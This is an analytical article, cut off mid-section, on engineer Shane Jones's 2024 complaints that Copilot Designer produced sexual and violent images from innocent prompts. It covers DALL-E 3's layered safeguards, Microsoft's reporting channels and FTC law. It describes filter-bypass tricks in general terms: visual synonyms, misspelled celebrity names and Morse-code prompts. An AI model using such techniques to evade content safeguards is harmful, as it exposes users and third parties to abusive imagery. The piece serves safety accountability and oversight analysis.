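# Shane Jones's 2024 letters to the FTC and Microsoft's board about Copilot Designer

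## What Copilot Designer produced and how strong the evidence is

On March 6, 2024, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, sent two letters about Copilot Designer, the company's free tool that makes pictures from written requests ("prompts"). One went to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer protection law. The other, *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), went to the Microsoft board committee on environmental, social and public policy. Jones wrote that the tool added sexual and other harmful content that users had not asked for, and that Microsoft knew this but still marketed the tool as safe for everyone, including children. He asked the FTC to help educate the public about the risks and the board to open independent investigations.

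Jones worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers, according to O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*. He tested Copilot Designer in his own time and called this "personal red teaming". Red teaming means testing a product by deliberately looking for ways it fails or does harm. Some coverage, such as GZERO Media's, presented the testing as his assigned job. Microsoft told Axios, for its report *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws*, that it had dedicated red teams and that Jones belonged to none of them. His findings are therefore those of a technically skilled user, not of Microsoft's own testing programme.

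### How a prompt becomes an image

Microsoft launched Copilot Designer in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. In October 2023 it moved the tool to DALL-E 3, a new image model from its partner OpenAI. DALL-E 3 is a diffusion model, which starts from random visual noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture that fits the text. The model learns to match images to text from a very large collection of captioned images. Patterns in that collection fill in whatever the prompt leaves open, which is nearly everything when the prompt is two words long.

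A system card is a developer's published report on a model's risks, tests and protections. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes safeguards at several stages, from the training data to the image shown to the user.

1. Before training, OpenAI filtered out the most explicit sexual and violent images and some hate symbols. It loosened the broad filters it had used for the previous model, partly because they had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, and added narrower filters for graphic material.
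2. When a request comes in, ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, may refuse it. Classifiers (models that sort text or images into allowed and forbidden) also check the user's messages.
3. Blocklists catch particular words and names.
4. ChatGPT rewrites what remains into a longer and more specific prompt, taking out the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms.
5. Other classifiers examine the finished picture and can block it before the user sees it.
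6. If a classifier detects sexual content in the picture, the system sends the prompt back to DALL-E 3 for a second sampling pass, in which the classifier steers the removal of noise away from images of that sort.

None of these layers catches everything. In OpenAI's own tests, the best version of the classifier for sexual content caught 93.9% of such images in a set drawn from early users and 78.1% in a set of 64 hard cases, many of which had only a small offensive area. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of harmless images in another set. A stricter setting would catch more sexual images but block more harmless ones. Soon after Bing Image Creator moved to DALL-E 3, it blocked some users' harmless prompts, including one for a cat with a cowboy hat and boots, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts*. *InGuard* (2026) still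 treats a check on the prompt plus a check on the finished image as the conventional design.

The same model can behave differently in two products because much of this protection sits outside the model. OpenAI's red teamers tested DALL-E 3 through both ChatGPT and the API, which lets other software use the model. OpenAI noted that the two routes sometimes had different safeguards and so could give different results. In January 2024, it told GeekWire that the filtering of training data and the steering by classifiers were part of the underlying model, while the refusals and the filtering of finished images were added for ChatGPT and its own API.

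Microsoft's *Create images with your words* (2023) says the tool included OpenAI's safeguards "plus additional protections" and blocked harmful prompts with a warning. Microsoft's later announcement, *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, adds that a moderation system removed harmful images. Neither announcement describes a prompt-rewriting step like ChatGPT's. If Copilot Designer had none, a prompt such as "car accident" reached the model as just those two words. Tech Wire Asia's *DALL-E 3 AI image generator now available for everyone inside Bing* notes that Bing Chat and Bing Image Creator gave different results for the same prompt.

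Jones came to a similar view. He told O'Brien that the "core issue" was in DALL-E 3 but that ChatGPT's own safeguards dealt with many of the problems he saw in Copilot Designer. This strengthens his case against Microsoft, since it suggests that better protection was available for the same model. But it fits poorly with his December 2023 open letter, which urged OpenAI to suspend DALL-E 3 in its own products as well.

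### The bypass

Jones made two claims about the technology, and the evidence is much stronger for one than for the other. The first was that he had found a bypass, a way to get forbidden images past DALL-E 3's safeguards. The second was that Copilot Designer gave unsolicited harmful output, meaning harmful images from innocent prompts. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2024) drew much the same distinction in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, a month before Jones wrote to the FTC. They used "harm amplification" to mean harmful content in an image that the prompt had not explicitly requested. They argued that it may be a greater risk than deliberately adversarial prompts because it exposes people who were not looking for it.

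Jones reported the bypass to Microsoft on December 1, 2023. Two weeks later he wrote that it still worked and made "disturbing, violent images" possible. He left the method out of his public letters, so outsiders could not test it. Microsoft and OpenAI both said that his technique did not get past their safeguards.

Filter bypasses were not new. OpenAI had described how testers used "visual synonyms", asking for "red liquid" where a filter would catch "blood". The Decoder reported in December 2023 that the artist Josh McDuffie had developed prompts that got violent images out of Bing Image Creator. These precedents make it plausible that Jones found a real bypass, but they do not confirm his technique. His account is the only public evidence for it, and two companies with an interest in denying the bypass dispute that account.

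### Harmful images from innocent prompts

Jones documented the unsolicited output much better. In a February 2024 post on an internal Microsoft forum, which he attached to the board letter, he reported that the prompt "car accident", with nothing added, had produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in only her underwear, and several of women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking in front of the car. He wrote that the prompt "pro choice" routinely gave images that were "insensitive or outright alarming". Gizmodo's *Microsoft Copilot Generates Demons When Prompted for Abortion Rights Images, Employee Says* describes sharp-toothed demons about to devour a baby and a woman smiling as she bled.

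Other examples in the same post are weaker evidence of unsolicited harm. The prompt "Teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles" describes armed teenagers, and the tool produced them. The prompt "teenagers 420 party", which Axios cites from CNBC's coverage, contains a common slang term for cannabis, so drug use in the picture is unsurprising. It is fair to ask whether a tool open to children should refuse such requests, but that is a separate issue from harmful content the user didn't request, as with the prompt "car accident". Axios also judged some of the results less dangerous than others because similar images are easy to find on social media and in search results. Jones himself wrote that the tool did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood.

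With the board letter he sent a link to an archive of more than 200 images that he found concerning, all from Copilot Designer. Several news organisations, CNN among them, reported the archive without describing any test of their own. Others did try the tool:

- CNBC, which broke the story of the March letters, produced images similar to Jones's, according to both Gizmodo and GZERO Media. Its coverage also included Disney characters on weapons and in the ruins of Gaza, though the summary in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator* leaves open which of these CNBC made and which Jones showed its reporters.
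- Gizmodo tried and could not reproduce the images.
- Avram Piltch of Tom's Hardware entered "Jewish boss" several times. Almost every picture was a stereotype of an ultra-Orthodox man, often comical or menacing, and some of the men were playing with money. He also got a pistol decorated in the style of Elsa from *Frozen*, but he had asked for an "Elsa-branded pistol".

Piltch's "Jewish boss" result is probably the most useful of these, because he chose the prompt himself and didn't ask for anything offensive. It shows the same kind of fault in a category that Jones had not stressed. Gizmodo's failure is weaker evidence than it may seem. If one prompt in 50 gave a bad image, a reporter who tried 20 times would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong. Microsoft also blocked several of the reported prompts in March 2024, so a test's result could have depended on when it was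 run.

Researchers found the same weakness in DALL-E 3 using an automated system that searches for prompts which look safe but lead to unsafe pictures. *ART* (2024) reports that some of these prompts produced nudity, blood and violence in DALL-E 3 despite OpenAI's filters, but it presents this as a case study and gives no rate. Newer models have the same problem. In the tests behind *Going PLACES* (2026), participants in the Global South found that these models added sexualised or violent content in response to harmless prompts, and participants from two Indian states got pictures of child labour that their prompts did not call for. This is good evidence that Copilot Designer sometimes did what Jones described, but it does not establish how often.

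### The system card and the missing failure rate

Jones quoted OpenAI's system card in his letters to the FTC and the board and in his internal post to show that the companies had known of the problem. OpenAI wrote in the card that certain benign prompts "could occasionally lead DALL·E-early to generate suggestive or borderline racy content", especially in images of women. Jones quoted the passage accurately but did not explain that "DALL·E-early" was a prototype OpenAI had tried out with a small number of users before the release.

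Jones did not mention the next part of the card, where OpenAI described the second sampling pass as its remedy. OpenAI reported there that the tendency had "dropped to 0.7%" for the launch version on an adversarial set of prompts. It also included before-and-after pictures for prompts as innocent as a person enjoying a picnic in the park.

The passage supports part of what Jones used it to show. OpenAI knew of the tendency before release, and Microsoft very likely did too, since OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Bing and safety teams in the card for their help with safe deployment. But the passage isn't evidence that the fault persisted in the released model, so Jones had to rely on his own pictures from Copilot Designer to show that.

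The 0.7% rate does not mean that OpenAI had solved the problem, because the risk adds up over many prompts. If each prompt independently has a 0.7% chance of producing an unwanted sexual image, the chance that 100 prompts produce none is 0.993^100, or about 0.495. A school class that sent 100 prompts in a single lesson, which is feasible, would therefore have about a 50% chance of getting at least one such image.

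That sum illustrates how a small rate adds up in heavy use, and it is not an estimate for Copilot Designer. OpenAI measured its own system, and Microsoft's product had different safeguards around the model. The figure covers only sexual content, so it does not apply to the "pro choice" pictures. It also depends on the prompts. OpenAI used benign but "potentially leading" prompts of the sort that had caused failures in early versions, and ordinary requests to the same system would presumably produce sexual content less often. Other prompts can give a far higher rate. *Position* (2024) reports that DALL-E 3 produced unsafe images in 17.75% of cases when prompts hinted at forbidden content without naming it. That is about 25 times OpenAI's figure, for a model of the same name, though the two tests also counted different kinds of content.

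Jones's archive can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because he did not report how many prompts he had entered. If it held 200 bad images, the rate would be 50% for 400 prompts but only 0.5% for 40,000. He was also looking for failures, so even a full count would overstate how often ordinary users got bad images. Microsoft said the tool had produced more than a billion images by October 2023, so even a failure rate of one in 100,000 would have meant more than 10,000 bad images.

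The best controlled evidence on rates came two years later and concerns research models. For *No Safe Dose* (2026), Friedrich, Helff and colleagues trained the same image model several times, varying the share of unsafe pictures in the training data from 0% to 9.6%. On a test made up mostly of adversarial prompts, the share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% as the share of unsafe training pictures increased. On safe prompts it stayed at about 1% regardless. In December 2023 Jones had urged OpenAI to begin its repairs by removing harmful content from the training data. If DALL-E 3 resembles these much smaller models, that would have helped mainly against people trying to provoke bad images and done little for the user who typed "car accident".

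Microsoft was in a far better position than Jones to measure the rate. On February 13, 2024, the day before his internal post, Microsoft said in *Making our generative AI products safer for consumers* that it tested its AI systems for such risks "at scale" before and after release. It gave no failure rates for Designer or any other product.

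## Reporting the problem inside Microsoft and to OpenAI

In December 2023 Jones reported the bypass to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. By February 2024 he was mostly complaining about the harmful images that Copilot Designer made from innocent prompts. Managers discussed those images with him but refused his requests.

### Report It Now and OpenAI's website

On December 1, 2023, Jones told his managers about the bypass, and they told him to also file it in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. The security team replied the same day that it monitored Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cybersecurity threats, and that the problem he reported did not seem to affect either. It suggested that he "submit feedback over Open AI website" and closed the case. Jones later gave GeekWire the text of the reply.

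The team did not say whether it had tried the technique. Judging by the wording of its reply, it did not need to try it, because it was only deciding whether handling the problem was its job.

After the security team closed his case, Jones took its advice and sent the details through OpenAI's website on December 9. He says he heard nothing back. OpenAI later confirmed that it had received a report from him, but it did not give a date or mention any reply.

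### The open letter and its deletion

On the morning of December 14, five days after writing to OpenAI, Jones posted an open letter on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He addressed it to the three members of OpenAI's board (Bret Taylor, Lawrence Summers and Adam D'Angelo) and to Microsoft, which had an observer's seat on the board. He began by stating that the letter gave his personal opinions and not those of his employer. He asked them to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately in OpenAI's products and API. He said that he had reported a vulnerability to both companies and that it could still be exploited that morning. He also argued that the model was a public safety risk, especially for children and people affected by violence, and that OpenAI would probably have to retrain it before releasing it again.

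The letter did not criticize Microsoft or mention Copilot Designer, and it came nearly three months before he wrote to the FTC. The post he deleted was therefore a complaint against a different company, not the complaint that made him known in March.

Five days is a short wait for an answer about a security flaw. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied the reporting policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found that some set time limits as long as 90 days. However, Jones did not explain in his letter how to use the bypass, only that it existed.

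Jones promptly told his managers about the post, because they already knew of his concerns and because Microsoft was an observer on the board he was addressing. His manager soon relayed a demand from Microsoft's legal department, Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA), that he delete it. According to Jones's January 2024 letter to officials, the manager said CELA would email its specific justification very soon, but Jones had to delete the post without waiting for it. He reluctantly did so. He says the explanation never came, although he asked for it repeatedly over the next month and offered to help fix the vulnerability. In March he told Microsoft's board that CELA still refused to communicate with him directly.

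This account of the deletion comes only from Jones, who knew of CELA's demand only through his manager. Microsoft did not mention the deletion in the statements that GeekWire and O'Brien quoted. Still, the account is more credible because Jones repeated it to Microsoft's directors, who could have checked it with his manager.

In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, Jones asked Microsoft's directors to find out whether the company's legal department, CELA, had interfered with OpenAI's board. A non-profit governed OpenAI, and its charter stated that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", whereas Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping DALL-E 3 available. Jones did not know whether Microsoft had passed his letter on to OpenAI's board or had only wanted to avoid bad press.

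The evidence for interference is weak. Deleting a public post does not keep a letter from the people it is addressed to, and Jones did not say that anyone had forbidden him to write to them privately. Microsoft had referred him to OpenAI two weeks earlier. CELA could also have had an ordinary reason to object, such as not wanting an employee to publicize an unfixed flaw in a partner's product, though that would not settle whether the demand was lawful. But if Jones's account is right, CELA never gave him a reason, so he could not rule out interference.

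### The companies' answer on the bypass

Microsoft and OpenAI responded on January 30, 2024, after GeekWire obtained the letter Jones had sent to officials that day. Microsoft said it had investigated and found that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. OpenAI said it had investigated immediately and reached the same conclusion about its own safety systems. Microsoft later added that it had pointed Jones to OpenAI's reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product, and that one of its senior product leaders had also passed his feedback to OpenAI, "who investigated the matter right away".

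Most of this is compatible with Jones's account. A product leader could have passed on the report, and OpenAI could have tested it, without anyone telling him. Neither company gave a date for its investigation or claimed to have told him the result. Jones said that by five o'clock that afternoon nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns.

Microsoft and Jones disagree about whether he had used the proper channels. Microsoft said it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" so that it could test his concerns before he took them public, and it said much the same to O'Brien in March. Jones answered with the text of the Report It Now reply. His evidence is stronger, because he could quote Microsoft's security team closing his case two weeks before he posted anything in public.

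It is much harder to say who was right about the bypass. Jones claimed to have got past "some of the content filtering safeguards" and wrote that he could use the technique to make disturbing, violent images. A technique can defeat one layer of safeguards while another still stops the worst pictures. Both Jones and the companies could have been right, but only if the companies regarded the images he described as permissible, or tested the technique after some other change had stopped it working. Neither company published its tests, so this is guesswork.

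According to AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by an organisation that helps AI whistleblowers, OpenAI eventually met Jones to discuss his concerns. It also publicly thanked him for a later discovery about its GPT-4 model. Users could get DALL-E 3 images from prompts that the system would have refused in English if they wrote them in Morse code. This makes Jones's earlier claim somewhat more plausible because it shows he could find a real bypass, but it is only weak evidence that the one he reported in December worked.

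### The Office of Responsible AI and the February post

Jones kept testing over the winter and sent several reports to the Office of Responsible AI, which sets Microsoft's AI rules. The reports included sexualised pictures of women that Copilot Designer had made from unrelated prompts. On February 14, 2024, he posted on Senior Leader Connection, a community on Microsoft's internal social network, and called on the company to withdraw the tool until it had fixed the problems. He quoted the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said "we have to act" when asked about deepfakes in a television interview. Jones told the board that the post had received more than 70,000 views, and he did not report any demand to delete it.

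He also met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer. According to AIWI, a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged for him to meet employees who worked on responsible AI. When Microsoft would not withdraw the product, Jones asked it instead to add a warning inside the product and change the Android app's age rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+". Microsoft had done neither by March 6.

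Press reports differed on whether Microsoft had ignored Jones. Higgins (2024), in *Microsoft AI engineer raises concerns over image generation tech*, wrote that a lack of internal response had led him to go public. Roth, in *Microsoft AI engineer warns FTC about Copilot Designer safety concerns*, used Jones's word in writing that Microsoft had "refused" to take the tool down. CNBC's article, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Engineer Warns Company's AI Tool Creates Violent, Sexual Images, Ignores Copyrights*, said that Microsoft acknowledged his concerns but was unwilling to withdraw the product.

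If Jones's account is accurate, "ignored" is a fair word for OpenAI's silence after his submission to its website and for CELA's failure to explain itself. It does not fit the other responses, since the security team answered within a day and the managers in charge of the product heard him out before saying no. In one respect, their refusal is worse for Microsoft than silence would have been, because it means they knew about the pictures when they kept the "E for Everyone" rating.

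Jones overstated the problem when he told CNBC, in a remark that Higgins quotes, that there was "no place to report it" if harmful images began to spread, since he had already used at least four reporting channels inside Microsoft. His better point, in the same remark, was that he had no way to get such a problem dealt with immediately.

### Why the report had no clear owner

Security teams mostly work to stop people from reaching data, accounts or machines they have no right to use, and someone who tricks an image generator into making a gory picture doesn't gain that kind of access. Microsoft's rules already made this distinction when Jones reported the bypass. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* classified a manipulated response as out of scope if only the attacker saw it. Microsoft asked researchers to send such cases to the product's own feedback channel,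 as they would "other non-security bugs". It treated a flaw as more serious if the output reached other users or influenced decisions about them.

Jones's bypass, as he described it in public, fell outside that rule. The underwear picture from the prompt "car accident" fell even further outside it, because no one was attacking the system.

The artist Josh McDuffie had run into the same rule that autumn. On October 12, 2023, Microsoft launched a bounty programme for AI flaws, with rewards of up to $15,000. The eligible products included Bing Image Creator, as Copilot Designer was then called. According to The Washington Post's *Microsoft says its AI is safe* (2023), McDuffie submitted a prompt that produced extremely violent pictures, including some of politicians and members of ethnic minorities. Two days later, Microsoft rejected it because it did not meet the requirement for a "security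 vulnerability". He described the problem differently, and Microsoft rejected it again.

The Post's columnist then submitted the prompt himself and got the same rejection. He also tried a Bing form that had an option for reporting problematic images from the tool, but after a week he had heard nothing. The company conceded on November 27, only after he called Microsoft's chief communications officer, that "there is more we could have done". It said it was reviewing its internal process.

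Four days later the security team closed Jones's case. Whatever changes Microsoft was making had evidently not reached the people who handled Report It Now.

McDuffie's case also shows that a technique can work even when Microsoft rejects a report of it. The company rejected his method as ineligible three times, then acknowledged to The Washington Post on December 5 that his prompt had used "very specific language to bypass our system". Microsoft blocked the original prompt, but the columnist found that changing a few words still produced pictures of injured people.

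The relationship with OpenAI made it even less clear who should act. Only OpenAI could fix a problem in DALL-E 3's training, but Microsoft could act if Copilot Designer lacked a filter that ChatGPT had. A user can't tell from a bad picture which of these caused it. For example, the Post found that OpenAI's own version of DALL-E 3 blocked McDuffie's prompt, so if Microsoft had told him to take it to OpenAI, he would have been reporting a fault that OpenAI's product did not have. The security team sent Jones to OpenAI on the day he reported, and nothing in its reply suggests that it had first worked out whose safeguards had failed.

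The feedback channels that Microsoft recommended for such cases may also have been overloaded. According to finanzen.at, Jones told CNBC that the Copilot team received more than 1,000 messages a day about the product and dealt only with "the most blatant issues". He did not work on that team. If he was right, a single report of a strange picture was unlikely to get attention.

Other companies set similar limits on which flaws they accept. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the 264 companies they studied had no public channel for reporting flaws, and that only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Those that did almost always accepted reports of one customer gaining access to another's data. The policies mentioned harmful output 22 times, 10 times as in scope and 12 times as out of scope. Jailbreaking, which means prompting a model to ignore its safety rules, was listed as an eligible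 flaw in only three of 11 mentions. One reason Google gave for excluding jailbreaks was that they affect only the user's own session, which is essentially Microsoft's argument from 2023.

This line is defensible because security teams have to rank reports by the damage they could do, and a model that produces different results each time may always produce some bad output. But someone else then has to handle the reports they turn away. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of publicly reported AI incidents, while just 5% of the companies treated such problems as in scope.

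### The defects Jones named and Microsoft's rules now

In the board letter, Jones asked for an independent review and contrasted Microsoft's reporting of AI problems with its cybersecurity reporting, which he thought was robust. Most of his complaints were about the Office of Responsible AI's email address. They rest on his account, and he learned from a senior Copilot Designer leader that reports were not reaching the product team. The table compares his complaints with the rules Microsoft now publishes for outside researchers.

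| What Jones described in March 2024 | Microsoft's published rules in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No tracking number, and no system he knew of that followed a report through to a resolution | Researchers can file harmful content in the security team's online portal as "AI derived harm". The rules do not promise a tracking number. |
| No known deadline for a response, and apparently no round-the-clock monitoring | The rules set no deadline for content reports. |
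| One email address behind which were five employees | The rules do not cover this address. |
| Reports about Copilot Designer did not go on to its team | Microsoft says that reports help "guide product conversations", but does not undertake to forward each one. |

The portal option in Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised in April 2026, is an improvement because it lets people report harmful content through the same system as security flaws. McDuffie had no such option in 2023. However, Microsoft pays nothing for these reports, while it pays between $250 and $30,000 for a qualifying security flaw in Copilot. The list of eligible products no longer names the image generator separately.

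Microsoft currently classifies content problems by whether it will investigate them, and gives them no severity rating. It invites reports about "safety and societal harm". Its categories include sexual content, incitement to violence and fairness, and it notes that the list is incomplete.

Jones's best example may not qualify. The sexual category covers sexual violence, exploitation and "graphic sexual material", and an image of a woman in lingerie on the hood of a car may be none of these. A pattern of sexualising women might count as a fairness problem, but a researcher would need many pictures to show one. No category specifically covers harmful content that the user did not request, although Microsoft says it considers the "nature of user interaction".

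There is some evidence that Microsoft acts on safety reports from outsiders. In early 2025, its *Acknowledgements* page for people who helped make its AI safer had one entry, dated January 31. Piao and colleagues put Microsoft among the nine companies that did most to support reports of AI flaws.

These rules are all for outsiders, but Jones was complaining about the ways an employee could report a problem. Microsoft does not say in them whether the Office of Responsible AI still relies on a shared mailbox, or whether its reports now reach the product teams.

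Microsoft's advice about the bypass has not changed since December 1, 2023. It still tells researchers to report vulnerabilities in an OpenAI model directly to OpenAI. Piao and colleagues recommend that a company building on someone else's model either forward relevant reports or name the supplier and direct researchers to its policy. Microsoft names the supplier, but the researcher still has to work out which company is responsible for the flaw. At the time of their study, OpenAI excluded model safety problems from its bounty programme because they were not flaws it could fix directly. It accepted reports of them through a separate channel, without a reward.

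## Writing to Congress, the FTC and the board, and what followed

From late January 2024, Jones kept pressing inside Microsoft and also went to people with some power over the company. On January 30 he wrote to four officials who represented Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. On March 6 he wrote to the FTC and a committee of Microsoft's board.

| Recipient | Main charge | Requests | Known outcome |
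|---|---|---|---|
| Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and state attorney general Bob Ferguson (January 30) | Microsoft knew of DALL-E 3's risks and tried to silence him | Look into the risks and the companies' governance; create a government system for reporting and tracking AI risks, with protection from retaliation | A meeting with Senate committee staff in February; no reported action after it |
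| FTC chair Lina Khan (March 6) | Microsoft marketed Copilot Designer as safe for everyone, including children, without warning of known risks | Educate the public, especially parents and teachers; work with companies on safer AI and clearer disclosure | The FTC confirmed receipt and declined to comment |
| Microsoft's board committee (March 6) | The legal department may have interfered with OpenAI's board, managers marketed risky products without disclosure, and AI incident reporting was inadequate | Two independent investigations and an independent review of incident reporting | No public answer |

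The FTC letter was the narrowest. Jones left out the bypass and the deleted post, which was probably sensible because the harmful images from innocent prompts were both a consumer problem and the best-documented part of his case. More surprisingly, he didn't ask for an investigation, even though the FTC, unlike most organisations that can educate parents, can force Microsoft to hand over documents. In *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* he told the board that he wanted parents and teachers to be able to decide whether the tool suited their home or classroom.

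He attached the other two letters to the one for the board and offered the directors the documents he had given to Senate staff. His request that the investigations be independent made sense, because the first would have examined the conduct of Microsoft's own legal department.

### The Taylor Swift images and the January letter

The January letter followed a scandal over sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift. The first appeared on the message board 4chan on January 6 and the images reached X on January 18, according to a news report collected by the AI Incident Database. The social network analysis firm Graphika traced them to a 4chan game in which users tried to make lewd pictures of famous women. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that the 4chan thread encouraged people to bypass the safeguards of several tools, including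 DALL-E, Microsoft Designer and Bing Image Creator.

On January 25, the news site 404 Media reported that the images had come from 4chan and from a Telegram group for abusive images of women, where members commonly used Microsoft Designer. Five days later, Jones cited that report in his letter as an example of the abuse he had worried about in December.

This evidence is circumstantial because it shows which tools the group used but does not tie any particular picture of Swift to Designer. OpenAI said nobody had made the images with ChatGPT or its API, which leaves Microsoft's products as a possible source. Microsoft said it could not reproduce the images and had found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its filters for explicit content, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Designer Adds New Safeguards to Block AI-Generated Porn Deepfakes*.

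There is better evidence that Designer had a weakness of this kind. Users had reportedly got round its safeguards by misspelling celebrities' names and describing sexual scenes without sexual words. Microsoft strengthened its prompt filters within days of the first report, and 404 Media then found that these tricks no longer worked (*Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*). VentureBeat cited critics who thought the changes might protect celebrities but not less famous people.

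The episode helps Jones's case in one respect, because he had reported his bypass on December 1, five weeks before the first Swift image appeared, and Microsoft had time to look for related weaknesses. But without knowing his method, nobody outside the companies can tell whether blocking it would have stopped the people on 4chan. The episode has little to do with his March complaint to the FTC, because the makers of the Swift images were trying to produce harmful pictures.

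In February Jones met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, which Cantwell chaired. AIWI's account of the case mentions the meeting but no hearing, inquiry or other result, and no reply from the attorney general. Jones had given few details of the government reporting system he wanted, such as which agency would run it or what it could make a company do.

### What the FTC could do with his letter

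Under the FTC's *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), part of the agency's rules, a complaint from a member of the public can start an investigation. The complainant needs no special form and does not become a party to any resulting case. The FTC can also open an investigation on its own initiative, so it mattered little that Jones had not asked for one.

If its commissioners authorise it, the FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which compels a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give testimony. The largest gap in Jones's evidence was the lack of a failure rate, which the FTC could have filled by demanding Microsoft's test results.

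An investigation can end with no action, a formal complaint, or a settlement in which the company agrees to stop a practice without admitting that it broke the law.

The FTC normally keeps its investigations secret. In *If the FTC comes to call* (2015), a post about data security cases reprinted by Dissent, FTC official Mark Eichorn explained that the agency cannot disclose whether anyone is under investigation. Staff may tell potential witnesses, and Jones would have been an obvious one. There are exceptions, such as in January 2024, when the FTC announced an inquiry into Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. Its spokesman Douglas Farrar told Axios that the agency had received Jones's letter and had no comment, which is the answer one would expect whether or not it was investigating.

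### Whether the marketing was deceptive

US law forbids both deceptive and unfair practices, and the FTC applies a separate test to each. In its policy statement on deception, the FTC (1983) set three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC does not have to prove that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. If the seller targets a group such as children, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
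3. It is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do.

Jones objected to the slogan "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device.", the "E for Everyone" rating of the Android app and the lack of a warning in the product. The slogan is the weakest support for his complaint, because it came from a Super Bowl advertisement for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and most viewers would have understood it as a claim about where they could use the product. But the FTC judges the overall impression that a company's marketing creates, so the slogan might have added a little to a case based on other evidence.

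The age rating is a much better basis for a case. Google describes apps rated "Everyone" in its Play store as generally suitable for all ages, with at most mild violence and infrequent mild language. Even "minimal suggestive themes" belong in the next category, for ages 10 and up. The underwear picture from the prompt "car accident" does not fit the "Everyone" description. Google has developers fill in the rating questionnaire themselves, so Microsoft would have had trouble blaming the store. The rating is material because parents use ratings to choose apps.

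The FTC had brought a case over an age rating before. In 2006 the companies behind the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* settled charges that they had advertised its "Mature" rating without disclosing that the discs contained nude characters and a disabled sex game. Jones's complaint was stronger in one respect, because players needed extra software or cheat codes to reach this content, whereas Copilot Designer could show sexualised images to someone who had typed two ordinary words. However, the game's content was fixed and anyone could verify it, and the rating board had already changed the rating to "Adults Only". Copilot Designer's output varied between attempts, and no rating body is known to have objected.

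The FTC required the game companies to disclose content relevant to a rating, to stop misrepresenting ratings and to set up a system for reviewing all of a game's content before submitting it. It did not fine them. A similar settlement with Microsoft would have come close to the warning and higher age rating that Jones had asked his managers for.

The lack of a warning would not have been deceptive by itself. The FTC treats an omission, even of useful information, as deceptive only if it makes something else misleading, such as a rating that leads parents to think the app suits all ages. If so, Microsoft's knowledge counts against it, because the FTC presumes that missing information is material when the seller knew, or should have known, that ordinary consumers would need it. Microsoft had Jones's reports, and it very likely knew about OpenAI's findings.

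Microsoft would have had a serious defence to a deception claim. Jones cited no advertisement promising that the tool would never make a bad picture, and many people already knew that image generators make mistakes. The FTC looks closely before it brings a deception case over an inexpensive, frequently bought product that consumers can easily judge, and Copilot Designer was free to try. The FTC also considers whether people could have got the missing information elsewhere, and OpenAI had published the risk in its system card.

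The point about publication seems weak for media-literate adults and weaker for parents choosing an app, who are unlikely to read another company's technical report. The FTC warns that even fine print supplied with a product may not correct a misleading headline. Users also cannot easily judge a rare fault by trying the tool, since they may see nothing wrong for weeks. Microsoft's better argument is that the fault might have been too rare to make the rating misleading. Without the failure rate, it is hard to say more than that the rating gave the FTC reasonable grounds to investigate.

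### Whether it was unfair

A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The FTC explained this test in a 1980 letter to two senators, and Congress later wrote it into law.

Jones would have had a strong case on two of the three parts of the FTC's unfairness test. Someone who types "car accident" has no reason to expect a sexualised picture and so can't avoid it. Users would have lost some benefits if the tool had been withdrawn, but very little if a warning had been added.

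Substantial injury would be hard to show, because the FTC usually takes it to mean financial loss or a risk to health or safety. The FTC wrote that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair" and that it would not ban an advertisement merely for offending some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. The harm from the demons that Copilot Designer drew for "pro choice" is hard to distinguish from that kind of offence. The FTC did act over a free product that endangered children in a 1973 case, but the product was sample razor blades and the danger was physical.

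Jones's best answer would have been that an injury can also count as substantial if it does a small harm to many people. Copilot Designer had a very large number of users, and OpenAI had said in its system card that studies linked greater exposure to sexually objectifying images with harm to the mental and physical well-being of girls and women. But those studies concern repeated exposure, and one unexpected picture may do no measurable harm. The unfairness case was therefore considerably weaker than the deception case.

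### What Microsoft changed in March

Microsoft's first public response was polite. It told O'Brien that it appreciated Jones's "effort in studying and testing" its technology.

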